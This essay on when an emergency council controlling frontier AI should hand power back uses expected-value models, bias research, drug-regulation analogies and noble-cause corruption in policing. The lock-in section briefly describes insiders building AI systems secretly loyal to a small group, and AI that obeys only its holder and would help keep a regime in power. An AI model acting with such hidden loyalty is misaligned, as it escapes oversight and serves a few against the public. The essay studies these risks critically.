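OpenAI began partly out of fear of a rival. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. Google owned DeepMind, the leading AI laboratory. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit that December. Two months later, Musk told colleagues that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and that it would be very bad news if it won. He said its philosophy was one mind ruling the world.

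By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders thought they would need far more money than donations could provide, and they discussed creating a for-profit company. They then had to decide who would control it. At the end of August, Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI who also worked with Musk, told him that Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, were asking whether he really needed absolute control. They seemed willing to accept it for two or three years, but wanted an ironclad agreement that power would be distributed afterwards and that no one person would control AGI. Musk replied that this was very annoying and that they should go and start a company.

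In September Musk described a structure in which he would clearly have control at first, though he said this would change quickly. He imagined a board that might grow to about sixteen people if it ended up deciding the fate of the world. His proposal resembled the invented council's emergency control, since one party would start with exceptional power and promise to share it later.

Sutskever and Brockman replied on 20 September in an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they wanted to work with Musk and had been willing to give up equity and make themselves easy to fire, but had been careless about what control would mean for the world. The proposed structure, they said, gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want this, but the negotiation had convinced them that control was extremely important to him. He insisted on being chief executive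 so that everyone would know he was in charge, though he said he hated the job. They feared that he would keep control once the company was close to AGI, whatever his current intentions.

Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power over him. They disagreed, because once OpenAI was on course for AGI, the company would matter much more than any individual. They also reminded him why OpenAI existed. He was worried that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and so were they. They therefore thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

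In the email, Sutskever and Brockman also told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it related to his political goals.

Musk wrote back that he had had enough. He said they could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. The next day, Altman said he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Musk left the board in February 2018, and OpenAI created a for-profit arm the following year. In 2023, Musk founded a competitor, xAI.

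In these letters, the fear that Hassabis might become a dictator served first as a reason to build a strong rival organisation and then as a reason not to let anybody control it. Sutskever and Brockman had the better argument about structure. They objected to an arrangement that would be safe only if Musk kept his word, so they didn't need to prove that he was malicious. Their evidence came from what he had said and demanded in the negotiation, which made it more specific than a general suspicion of ambitious men. All of them feared a dictatorship under Hassabis, but the email contains no comparable evidence about him.

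Their distrust didn't reduce the number of groups racing to build AGI. It may have added one, although Musk had other reasons for founding xAI and might have done so anyway.

### Recognising a rival who really is dangerous

A defender of the council could accept all of this and reply that some rivals are as bad as they look. In the 1930s many people in Britain thought Churchill was obsessed with Germany. In September 1938 Hitler said that the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia, was his last territorial demand in Europe. German troops entered Prague less than six months later. Churchill's suspicion was correct, and a psychologist who attributed it to his love of power would have overlooked a real threat.

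By then the case against Hitler rested on public acts that anyone could check, including broken promises. A council that calls a successor dangerous should be able to point to similar acts, though usually far less extreme ones. Hiding an accident, punishing employees who reported one, or training a model after agreeing not to would be strong evidence against a company. Refusing to let inspectors in would also count, unless the council refused them too. A rival's ambition is much weaker evidence, because almost everyone who wants to run a powerful institution is ambitious.

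Outsiders could test whether the council was applying the same standard to everyone. They could remove the names from the safety records of the council, the ministry and the main companies, and ask experts with no stake in the result to rank the records. The test would be imperfect, because some experts would recognise the organisations from the details. But if the experts found the ministry's record no worse than the council's, the council would have to explain what it knew that they didn't.

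It would also help to ask people who had nothing to lose from a handover. If members who were about to retire thought as badly of the ministry as those who hoped for another term, ambition would be a less likely explanation. But after working together for years, they might share the same mistaken beliefs, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than an outsider's.

More evidence can make such judgments much more reliable. If the council in the screening example gave its 117 flagged candidates a second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, it would flag about 18 of the 19 reckless ones again but only 10 of the 98 others. About 65% of the candidates flagged twice would be reckless, compared with 16% of those flagged by the first test. Rejecting these 28 people would be sensible. The second test would also clear 88 sound candidates whom the first had wrongly flagged.

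Evidence against one successor can justify delaying a handover while people look for another, but it can justify indefinite control only if it applies to everyone who might take over, including a body made up of several groups that distrust each other. A nine-member council that rejected every such arrangement would need to explain why its own members were an exception.

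## The visible risks of handover and the hidden costs of keeping control

Every vote on an extension can go wrong in two ways. If the council hands over control before the ministry is ready, the ministry may fail to prevent a catastrophe that the council would have prevented. If the council keeps control after the ministry is ready, everybody suffers the harms of emergency rule for no benefit. The second mistake looks minor in the argument for an extension, because its third and fourth premises are that another period does little harm and that people can reconsider later.

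The harm from handing over control too early is easier to trace than the harm from keeping it too long. Suppose the council hands over control in March, and in November a model that the ministry approved shuts down every hospital in a large city. The disaster has a date and a list of victims, and journalists can look up who voted for the handover. Suppose instead that the council keeps control four years too long, which delays by four years a cancer drug that better AI would have helped to design. The deaths of patients in those years look like ordinary cancer deaths, and nobody tells the families that the drug could have existed by then.

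A council member who fears blame will not weigh these mistakes equally. Suppose both would do the public the same harm, but she has a 90% chance of being blamed for a premature handover and a 10% chance of being blamed for an unnecessary extension. If she cares only about the public, she should vote to extend when she thinks the ministry is more likely than not to be unready, but if she cares only about blame, she should do so whenever that chance exceeds 10%.

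### Why one mistake feels worse

People tend to judge harm more severely when someone causes it by acting than when someone lets it happen, which psychologists call *omission bias*. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) repeated a classic 1991 experiment on this bias with 313 American participants. In one scenario, a club tennis player about to face the professional Ivan Lendl in a final knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's salad dressing contains it. In some versions he recommends the dressing, and in others he keeps quiet while Lendl orders it. Each participant read only one version, and Lendl gets a stomach ache in all of them. The typical person who read about a harmful act judged it more immoral than about two-thirds of those who read about a harmful silence.

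*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) pooled 21 samples and found an average effect of about the same size, though the true effect could be much smaller. There were also some signs of publication bias, in which studies with positive results are more likely to be published. The effect was stronger for blame than for people's own decisions, so omission bias may better explain how the public would treat the council after a disaster than how its members would vote.

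The bias also favours an extension only if people see handing over as acting and keeping control as doing nothing. Most people would see it that way when control continues until somebody ends it. But if control expires unless somebody renews it, extending it is the act, and the same bias would favour handover.

*Status quo bias* is a preference for whatever is already in place. In 1988 the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser asked people how they would invest an inheritance, and found that people were more likely to choose an investment if much of the money was already in it. By its fifth renewal, the council would benefit from the same bias, and someone who was twelve when it took office would have known no other way of governing AI as an adult.

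Politicians have a further reason to leave emergency control in place. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that they care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. So they keep awkward questions off the agenda, find scapegoats and shift decisions to others. They even give up the freedom to decide when using it could have won them credit. If Weaver is right, a parliament might not want its authority over AI back, because voters would then blame it for the next accident.

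Officials have similar reasons for caution. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise* reports a study in which Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan showed elected officials performance figures. The figures made the elected officials more willing to hold public servants responsible, but only when performance was poor. A council could therefore expect little credit for quiet years and plenty of blame for a bad one. That might tempt its members to leave before anything went wrong, but a nervous member might think it safer to stay, because a disaster soon after a handover would still be blamed on those who had given up control.

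### The drug regulator's two errors

Drug regulators have faced both kinds of mistake for decades. The economist Alex Tabarrok argued in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suffers more for approving a bad drug than for failing to approve a good one. Newspapers can name some of the people a bad drug has killed, while those who die for lack of a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". A paper from the Mercatus Center likewise claims that the agency has become too cautious because it fears being blamed for products it approves.

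Both publishers favour lighter regulation, but the incentive they describe is easy to recognise. President Kennedy gave Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, a medal for refusing to approve thalidomide in the early 1960s. She was right to refuse, as the sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. It is hard to think of an official who received similar recognition for approving a good drug a year early.

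*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) estimates how strict the agency should be when approving drugs. A useless drug can do well in a trial by luck, and the usual standard gives it a 2.5% chance of passing. A stricter standard keeps out more useless drugs, but it also rejects more good ones or requires larger and slower trials. The paper uses figures on the death and disability each disease causes to find the standard for each disease that would harm patients least overall. For pancreatic cancer, that standard would give a useless drug a 23.9% to 27.8% chance of passing, about ten times the usual figure. For prostate cancer, the chance would be 1.2% to 1.5%, which is stricter than usual.

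The difference comes from how bad the disease is compared with a drug's side effects. In an earlier version of the paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) rated each harm on a scale where death counts as 1. They rated side effects at 0.07, prostate cancer at 0.05 and pancreatic cancer at 0.71. Somebody with pancreatic cancer therefore loses far more by missing a drug that works than by taking a useless one. By this method, the usual standard was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases they studied and too lax for the other five.

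These results rest on strong assumptions, for example that half the drugs under test work and that side effects are equally bad for every disease. They also can't show that fear of blame caused the errors. An agency that cared only about blame would presumably be too strict everywhere, so the pattern looks more like it came from applying one rule to very different diseases. The council could make the same mistake by demanding the same level of safety from the ministry however much harm another year of waiting would do. But a bad drug harms only the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it, so these results don't justify accepting a 25% chance of error for an AI that might kill everyone.

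### Benefits that arrive late

In the example, a year of council control did 0.05 units of harm, on a scale where a catastrophe counts as 100. That figure could be far too low, because much of the harm would be hard to see.

The largest loss from keeping control might be the benefits that people have to wait for. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch a superintelligence that might kill everyone, counting only the interests of people alive today. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since about 170,000 people already die every day. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would raise that to about 1,400 by keeping them as healthy as 20-year-olds. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means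 *x* must be below 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows people to wait while researchers make AI safer, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the danger starts very high and falls slowly. Suppose the danger starts at 50%. If research cuts it by a tenth each year, his basic formula has people wait until it is down to about 19%, which takes a little over nine years. If research halves it each year, they should wait until it is about 3%, which takes just under four. After that, another year of waiting would lose more lives than it saved. He suggests reaching AGI quickly and then being ready to pause briefly before deploying it fully.

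In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom read Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Another critic objected, in an online discussion of the paper, that its calculation assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that his stance is correct, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. He left the interests of future generations for later work.

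His basic model also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. In the model, 2.5% of people die each year, so that they live another 40 years on average. The actual figure is about 0.8% a year, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people alive now will die decades later.

Even so, the lower figure matters for the council. On a scale where the death of everyone alive is a loss of 100 units, an ordinary year's deaths are a loss of about three-quarters of a unit. If superintelligent medicine could have prevented all of those deaths and the council delayed it for the whole year, the loss would be more than twice the 0.30 units that the extension saves. If the council delayed it for only a month, the loss would be about 0.06 units. Somebody who also counts the billions of people who might live in the future would find both losses tiny compared with extinction. How bad it is to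 wait therefore depends partly on how much future people count morally, and partly on how much faster the ministry would go.

### Mistakes, decay and abuse

Mistakes last longer when nobody is allowed to challenge them. In 1948 the Soviet leadership endorsed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics, and Soviet universities stopped teaching genetics. Biologists abroad kept studying it, so anyone who could compare the results could see that Lysenko was wrong, yet he kept much of his influence until the mid-1960s. If a council with authority over all frontier AI wrongly rejected a promising way of making models safe, there might be no laboratory outside its control to show the mistake.

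The institutions meant to take over also get weaker with time. The ministry loses its experts, and judges who have not heard an AI case for ten years will be bad at hearing one. A parliamentary committee that sees only summaries will forget which questions to ask. The committee would lose its ability to supervise the council gradually, so nobody would attribute the loss to any particular extension.

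Exceptional powers also create opportunities for ordinary misconduct. In 2013 the inspector general of the US National Security Agency told a senator about 12 cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance powers. Several had spied on partners or former partners, and some cases were discovered only because the person responsible confessed. A member of an AI council could similarly refuse a licence to a company that had criticised her and give safety as the reason. If the evidence was secret, the company would find it very hard to prove that safety was a pretext.

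### When nobody can remove the holder

The worst hidden harm is *lock-in*, a state in which nobody can remove the holder of control or reverse its decisions any more. Suppose that each year of council control carries a 0.4% chance of lock-in, which would do 80 units of harm. That adds 0.32 units of expected harm a year to the 0.05 units of ordinary harm, for a total of 0.37, which is more than the 0.30 that a year of council control prevents. Under the same rule that previously led to an extension every year, the council would now hand over control at the first renewal.

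The break-even chance of lock-in is about 0.31% a year. A risk of that size is easy to ignore in any single vote, but over thirty years, a risk of 0.4% a year adds up to about an 11% chance of lock-in.

Lock-in also weakens the argument from enormous stakes. When extinction was the only enormous loss in the calculation, making it a billion times larger justified 101 extensions. But permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe too, so anyone who multiplies the loss from extinction by a billion has to do the same for tyranny. Scaling both losses equally doesn't change the comparison, and handover still has the lower expected loss, because 0.3% of 100 is less than 0.4% of 80.

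These results are sensitive to numbers that nobody knows. If the ministry also had a 0.1% chance each year of becoming impossible to remove, keeping the council would add only 0.3 percentage points to the chance of lock-in. The expected loss from the extra year would be 0.29 units, and the council should narrowly stay. On the other hand, the council's chance of becoming impossible to remove might grow as it collected staff, secrets and computing power. If that chance began at 0.1% and rose by 0.1 percentage points each year, while the ministry's stayed at zero, the first three extensions would be justified but the fourth would not.

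Evidence from other offices gives only a rough idea of the true figure. In a study of term limits by Versteeg and colleagues, presidents overstayed about one in six terms. That is much more than 0.4% a year, but overstaying falls far short of lock-in, because a revolt, a lost election or old age can still remove a president.

Lock-in is more likely under some arrangements than others. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider what would happen if all western work on AGI merged into one project. The merger would remove competitors with both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. It would also remove the commercial pressure to sell the best systems to everyone else, leaving people outside the project with weaker AI to protect their interests. A small group inside could more easily build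 systems secretly loyal to it, because fewer independent experts would be able to notice.

The government could build checks into such a project. It might let many companies sell access to the project's models, or ban the project from lobbying or investing in the media. Hadshar and Davidson think these checks would be less robust than competition, because a company must respond to its rivals to survive, while a government can reverse its own policy. They ask what would stop a project from ignoring the checks once it had enormous power.

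They also see advantages in a merger. Western companies would race each other less, and a single project might guard its models better. But it would also attract more determined thieves, and China might speed up in response. Their best guess is that centralising would be bad overall because it concentrates power, but they are very uncertain. The invented council should be somewhat less dangerous than a single project, because the companies it licenses still employ their own experts. It would lose this advantage if it took over the companies' laboratories.

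In *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (2018), the law professor Craig Lerner makes a similar case against world bodies. In the biblical story, the survivors of the Flood share one language and start building a tower to heaven to keep themselves safe, until God confuses their speech and scatters them. Lerner agrees with the story's lesson that division has benefits. He argues that voters can hold states to account more easily than vague international structures, and he thinks separate states are less likely to endanger humanity than a single global ruler "emboldened by a crusading faith to save Mankind".

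Lerner wrote about existential threats in general, and dividing power among countries helps with some of them more than others. If an asteroid is approaching, several countries can try different ways of deflecting it, and one success saves everyone. With AI, one reckless country might cause the catastrophe, so having many independent countries could increase the danger. His argument is better as a warning about lock-in than as a reason to think the world would be safe without any common control.

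### Whether the decision stays open

The fourth premise relies on *option value*, economists' term for the benefit of being able to decide later, which can be a good reason to wait. Suppose the ministry has a 60% chance of doing 10 units better than the council and a 40% chance of doing 10 units worse. Handing over now is worth 2 units on average. If parliament could wait five years and then know for certain which it would be, it would hand over only if the ministry were better, which is worth 6 units on average. The option to wait is therefore worth 4 units, before subtracting any harm done by the five-year delay.

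But waiting is useful only if parliament can still act on what it learns. Suppose it would lose 20 units if it found after five years that it could no longer remove the council. Waiting would then be better than handing over now only if parliament had at least an 85% chance of still being able to remove the council.

If the yearly chance of lock-in were 0.4%, parliament would have about a 98% chance of still being in charge after five years. Waiting would then be the better choice, provided the council let the ministry do enough for parliament to judge it.

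Parliament could also keep its legal right to end emergency control but become unable to use it. If only the council's staff could tell a safe model from a dangerous one, abolishing the council would leave nobody to do that work. Members of parliament would know this and vote for another extension every two years, and the official record would show each vote as a free decision.

Even people who remain free to launch a superintelligence may put it off for ever. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of cold water. Ordinary impatience would explain her hesitation only if she cared about half as much about anything that happened a minute later. When the launch date arrives, people might similarly say "not today", set a new date and do the same again. Consistent people could also delay for ever. If the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged,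 each generation may sensibly prefer to wait a few decades, and the next will have its own reasons for delay.

Bostrom is discussing the launch of a superintelligence, but a handover is just as easy to postpone. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay if several groups could act. He is more worried about a single dominant actor, or an international body with broad discretion over timing. A leading company that pauses by itself has to resume once a competitor catches up, but a worldwide ban that governments strictly enforce has no such limit. He warns that a short moratorium could become permanent, and that the apparatus needed to enforce it could push the world towards totalitarianism.

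He also models a series of safety tests and finds that the best policy is to launch early if an AI keeps passing and late if it keeps failing, which does better than any fixed date. But he points out that the tests' value depends on whether decision-makers will let the results change their minds. The same is true of a review of the council's powers.

### Looking at the risks on both sides

In their 2006 paper *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias. They were writing about whether to raise human intelligence by medical means. Some people think raising it would be bad, but few of them think lowering it would be good. Those who think both changes would be bad must believe the present level is about right, and Bostrom and Ord say they owe an explanation of why.

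At a renewal, one could ask the council's members whether their authority should be smaller. If they say that would be too dangerous, one could then ask whether it should be larger and cover, say, medium-sized models and university research. Members who reject both changes need to explain why the powers that parliament happened to grant in the first emergency are still the right ones. They might have good reasons, since parliament may have chosen those powers after careful study and every change brings some disruption. Members who would welcome more authority are consistent, but they have shown the public that further extensions are likely to bring broader powers.

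A variation on the test leaves out the disruption of a handover. Suppose parliament had never created the council, and the ministry had been in charge for the past ten years, with the staff it could have trained in that time. Would anybody now propose giving nine people control of all frontier AI for two years? If not, the case for keeping the council rests largely on its already being in charge, and on a weakness in the ministry that the council helped to cause.

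Under the strong form of the *precautionary principle*, governments should act against any serious possible danger, even when the evidence is uncertain. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that this forbids every choice, because acting, not acting and everything in between all carry dangers. Banning a drug, for example, may kill the patients who needed it. He thought the principle seems to guide decisions only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

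"Better safe than sorry" doesn't by itself justify extending control of AI. Handover risks a catastrophe and an extension risks lock-in, so a cautious person still has to compare the two risks. Sunstein defended a narrower rule for catastrophes, under which people who can't estimate the probabilities should guard against the worst outcome. That rule supports an extension if extinction is clearly worse than permanent tyranny, but it is much less helpful to someone who thinks the two are about equally bad.

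### What defenders of a longer stay can answer

Defenders of the council can say that extinction is worse than tyranny because it is final and tyrannies fall. Nazi rule in Germany lasted 12 years and the Soviet Union lasted 69. If apparent lock-in would eventually end, the loss might be 8 units instead of 80. The expected loss from a year of council control would then be about 0.08 units. If the ministry improved enough to shrink the risk gap by a fifth each year, the council could justify six extensions under the rule, compared with nine if there were no danger of lock-in.

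This is a serious reply, and 80 units may well be too many. But past tyrannies fell for reasons that might not apply to a holder of advanced AI. Foreign armies defeated the Nazis, and a holder with worldwide control would have no foreign enemies. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. AI systems that obeyed only the holder would carry out such an order. The reply is much more convincing about a national agency with a veto than about a body that commands the most capable AI in the world.

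Some of the losses from keeping control are also visible. The three companies waiting to train larger models would know what the council was costing them and could hire lobbyists to say so. In October 1988 about a thousand AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency later sped up its approvals. Those patients could protest because they knew that they were ill and that the drugs existed, but people can't protest the loss of an invention that nobody has made. A council might therefore hear much more about lost profits than about lost medicines, and could even hand over control too early under pressure from the companies.

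A premature handover can also do harm that goes unnoticed. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and it poisoned children for decades before most governments banned it. The harm was gradual, and few families ever learned what the lead had done to them. A ministry that was too lax about AI in schools or banks might do similar damage. The council's members would have little reason to fear blame for handing over too soon, so the fear of blame that makes them too cautious about sudden disasters could make them too careless about gradual harm.

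## How a good cause can justify breaking the limits on power

The invented council has kept to the rules so far. Its members may be wrong about AI, the ministry or the harm waiting would do, but they ask parliament for every extension and don't lie to get it. Still, people who think they are preventing human extinction might come to see cheating in a vote as a duty if an honest vote could end their work.

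*Noble-cause corruption* is wrongdoing or rule-breaking by an official who believes that a good end requires it. The idea comes from the study of policing, where officers often feel sure who committed a crime before they can prove it.

### The Dirty Harry problem

In the 1971 film *Dirty Harry*, a killer buries a 14-year-old girl alive and claims she will soon run out of air. Inspector Harry Callahan catches him, shoots him in the leg and stands on the wound until he says where she is. The girl is already dead, and the killer goes free because Callahan got the evidence illegally.

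In *The Dirty Harry Problem*, the criminologist Klockars (1980) used the film *Dirty Harry* to describe a dilemma in police work. Sometimes only a dirty means will achieve an urgent and unquestionably good end. An officer in that position does wrong whether he tortures the suspect or refuses and abandons the kidnapped girl.

Few real situations meet all of these conditions, and the officer has to judge for himself whether they hold. Even Callahan was mistaken, since torture could not save a girl who had already died. For the council, a dirty means would almost never be the only one that works, because it can tell parliament what it fears and ask for more time.

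Klockars concluded that officers who use dirty means for compelling ends must still face punishment, because otherwise police misbehaviour would become widespread. An officer who expects to go to prison will probably break the law only when he thinks a great deal depends on it. The threat of punishment works less well on people who think everything is at stake. Prison would hardly deter a council member who believed she was saving eight billion lives, even if her breach saved nobody.

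*Rethinking Noble Cause Corruption* (Kleinig, 2002) says the phrase "noble-cause corruption" came into use from the late 1980s, and explores what such labels imply about society's view of the behaviour. The message is mixed because the phrase calls the conduct corrupt but the cause noble. An officer who has lied in court would much rather be accused of noble-cause corruption than of perjury.

*Police Ethics* (Crank and Caldero, 2000) describes the cause as a moral commitment to making the world safer, which to most officers means getting bad guys off the street. It argues that officers already hold these values when they join, rather than learning them on the job. If members of an AI council also arrived with their values already formed, the risk would begin with the appointments. Parliament would naturally choose people who cared intensely about preventing a catastrophe, and those people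 would also be the most tempted to break a rule to prevent one.

### Corruption without private gain

Many definitions of corruption require an official to abuse power for private gain. Seumas Miller rejects this requirement in *Corruption*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In his account, an act corrupts an institution if it undermines the institution's processes or purposes, or damages the character of someone who works there. Usually the person responsible also intended or foresaw the harm, or should have foreseen it. A policeman who invents evidence against a man he thinks guilty corrupts the trial, even though he makes no money from it.

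Miller distinguishes corruption from *corrosion*, in which an institution decays without anyone intending or foreseeing it. His example is a court system whose budget shrinks so gradually that no one notices the judges getting worse. The ministry's loss of its best experts to the council would be corrosion at first. By the fifth renewal, the council should have seen what was happening, so continued neglect would start to count as corruption.

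An institution also has to be morally legitimate before anyone can corrupt it. A priest who married a mixed-race couple under apartheid broke the law, but Miller thinks he corrupted nothing, because the ban was wrong. A council could likewise argue that parliament's time limit was illegitimate because AI companies had lobbied for it. But the council got its authority from that parliament, so it would need to explain why the grant of power was valid and the limit was not.

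*Noble Cause Corruption in Politics* (Miller, 2007) applies the idea of noble-cause corruption to politicians as well as police. Miller thinks that people who commit it are typically mistaken or deceiving themselves about what is right, but he allows exceptions. Bribing an immigration official might be justified, all things considered, if it lets an ineligible friend enter Australia for life-saving treatment. A council that cheated to prevent extinction could argue that it was also saving lives. But it would be relying on its own forecast, whereas doctors can confirm that the friend is ill. It would also keep the power it had cheated to get, whereas the person who pays the bribe doesn't gain control of the immigration office.

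Officials who break the rules for personal gain usually get less help from colleagues than those who do it for a cause. A council member who sold an AI training licence would have to hide the money from her colleagues, but if she falsified a risk estimate to keep the council in office, they might help her and admire her for it. The two motives can also mix. In 1989 a jury convicted Oliver North, a former aide to President Reagan, of helping to obstruct Congress during a secret operation that he considered vital to the fight against communism. It also convicted him of accepting a free security system for his home. An appeals court later set the convictions aside because testimony he had given under immunity might have influenced witnesses.

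### Guilt and openness

Before he wrote about supreme emergencies in war, Michael Walzer described a different kind of official wrongdoing in a 1973 essay on *dirty hands*. In his example, a politician who believes that torture is always wrong orders the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where bombs are hidden in blocks of flats. Walzer thought the politician might be right to do so, but had still committed a crime and should feel and accept the guilt.

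The noble-cause officer, by contrast, tells himself that he has done nothing wrong, or nothing that matters. A leader who feels guilty about breaking the limits on his power is less likely to make a habit of it, and more likely to accept a court's judgment afterwards. But guilt is a weak limit, because a leader could feel terrible about cancelling one election and still cancel the next.

A leader can also break a rule openly and ask for approval, as Lincoln did when he enlarged the army before Congress agreed. Other people then know what the leader has done and can refuse to endorse it, so the decision does not rest entirely on one person's conscience. Breaking the rule can still be wrong, and popular leaders can get approval for terrible things.

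### Three cases

A detective who plants a bloody knife in a real murderer's home commits noble-cause corruption, even though the right man goes to prison. A trial is meant to check whether the police are right, and the detective has removed that check. If he is right nine times out of ten and plants evidence on 50 people, an average of five will be innocent. He feels equally sure about all 50, so he can't tell which ones are innocent, and the planted evidence makes it harder for anyone else to find out.

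Suppose the council commissions a study of the ministry a month before a renewal vote, and the study finds that the ministry is nearly ready to take over. Council members sincerely think that the study is flawed and that parliament will misread it, so they withhold it from parliament. They might be right about the flaws, but parliament is supposed to decide whether the council stays, and withholding the study takes part of that decision away from it.

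Hiding evidence can do a lot of damage even if everything published is true. Suppose parliament starts out 50% confident that the ministry is safe. A study is 80% likely to be reassuring if the ministry is safe and 30% likely if it isn't. Two reassuring studies and one alarming one should raise parliament's confidence to 67%. If the council publishes only the alarming one, parliament's confidence should fall to 22%.

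The council could answer that details in the study would help someone build a dangerous model. That might justify removing those details, or showing the study to a few members of parliament in private, but it does not justify hiding the conclusion.

In 1944, the US Supreme Court considered whether the army could exclude Japanese Americans from the West Coast. A naval intelligence report had found that only a small percentage posed a possible threat, and that the authorities had already identified the most dangerous of them or had them in custody. The government's chief advocate did not tell the court about the report, and the court ruled for the government. In 2011, the Justice Department admitted that failing to disclose the report was a mistake.

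A council that hid such a study would still believe in the danger, but it would no longer be the purely sincere council whose papers contain no lie. An auditor or a leak could expose the deception. Outsiders can check whether a council is honest with parliament much more easily than whether it sincerely believes what it says about AI.

In the last case, the council publishes all its evidence, asks for two more years, loses the vote and leaves. This isn't corruption, even if the council was wrong about the ministry and argued its case passionately. It isn't a case of dirty hands either, since nobody broke a rule. Until a council loses, though, outsiders can't be certain that it would accept defeat.

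*Noble Cause Corruption*, a textbook chapter on police ethics, relays four questions that an officer should ask before acting. They are whether the act is illegal, whether his department allows it, whether it is unethical, and whether any ethical system accepts it other than utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. The last question is especially useful for the council because the extension rule is based only on consequences. A council that used the rule for every decision would treat a lie to parliament as one more harm to weigh, and usually a small one.

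### From sincere belief to lasting breach

An honest council's first breach would probably be minor. Suppose the law requires it to publish every safety study within 30 days. Its members believe so strongly in preventing extinction that they stop weighing it against anything else, and the publication rule, which once seemed fair, now looks to them like paperwork that gets in the way. They publish an awkward study two months late. A researcher complains, and because the complaint might lose the council votes, they begin to see her as a danger to the mission and not just a nuisance. They don't want to give her more evidence to use against them, so they withhold the next awkward study.

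At that point a handover becomes dangerous for the council, because the ministry would inherit its files. Suppose each hidden study has a 10% chance of coming out while the council remains in charge and a 60% chance once the ministry takes over. With three hidden studies, the chance that at least one comes out is 27% if the council stays and 94% if it leaves. Members who fear exposure may still say they are staying for the sake of humanity, and may partly believe it.

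The burglaries of Richard Nixon's presidency followed a similar course. In 1971, after Daniel Ellsberg leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War, the White House set up a unit to stop leaks. Egil Krogh, a young lawyer who helped run it, believed that national security was at stake. He approved a covert operation in which burglars broke into the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist, where they found nothing useful. Two of the organisers, Howard Hunt and Gordon Liddy, went on to plan the Watergate break-in of 1972. When Hunt was facing prison for Watergate, Nixon's aides had an additional reason to pay for his silence, because he could also reveal the first burglary. Krogh pleaded guilty in 1973 and said that his sincere motives could not justify what he had done.

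This sequence is not inevitable. One council member might object to publishing the first study late, and the researcher might win her complaint. Early objections matter because, on Miller's account, corruption is usually a habit and each breach makes the next one easier. The punishment that Klockars recommends may deter the first breach, but it also gives officials who have already broken the limits another reason to stay in power. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission tried to deal with this problem after apartheid by offering amnesty for political crimes to people who confessed fully. It did not offer amnesty for crimes committed for personal gain.

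### What researchers have measured

Researchers have found it hard to measure noble-cause corruption directly. *The Noble Cause* (Crank, Flaherty and Giacomazzi, 2007) reports a survey that asked deputies in one sheriff's office in the western United States twelve questions about their commitment to the cause. The answers reflected three separate factors, so the noble cause seems to be several attitudes. The study found no link between these attitudes and crime, and only an inconsistent link with what the deputies thought of their administrators. The survey measured attitudes, but a deputy who badly wants to get criminals off the street may never plant evidence. *Noble Cause Corruption Revisited* (van Halderen and Kolthoff, 2017) still described research on the subject as exploratory, partly because scholars had not agreed on a definition.

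Psychologists have done more work on the related question of whether people with strong moral convictions care less about fair procedure. For *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, Skitka and Houston (2001) gave 136 students a newspaper report about a double murder. Depending on the version, the defendant was clearly guilty, clearly innocent or of uncertain guilt. The detective had either told the magistrate the truth to get a search warrant or lied, and the jury either convicted or acquitted.

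When students knew whether the defendant was guilty, the detective's lie made no significant difference to how fair they thought the verdict was. Whether the verdict matched the defendant's guilt explained 41% of the variation in their ratings, and the procedure explained 3%. The lie did affect how fair they thought the investigation and trial had been, explaining 17% of the variation in those ratings. Apparently many of them saw that the process was unfair but were still content with the result.

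In a second experiment, 123 students each read one of several versions of a case in which the defendant died. He was either executed after a proper trial or shot on his way into court by a victim's father. Students who knew that he was guilty rated his death about equally fair in both cases. But only about 20 students read each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

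Procedure mattered more to students who did not know whether the defendant was guilty, and they thought his death much fairer after a trial than after a shooting. Someone who might be wrong has a reason to want a procedure that could catch the mistake. The students who ignored procedure had read a story that stated whether he was guilty. A council can never be that certain about AI, but its members might feel that they are.

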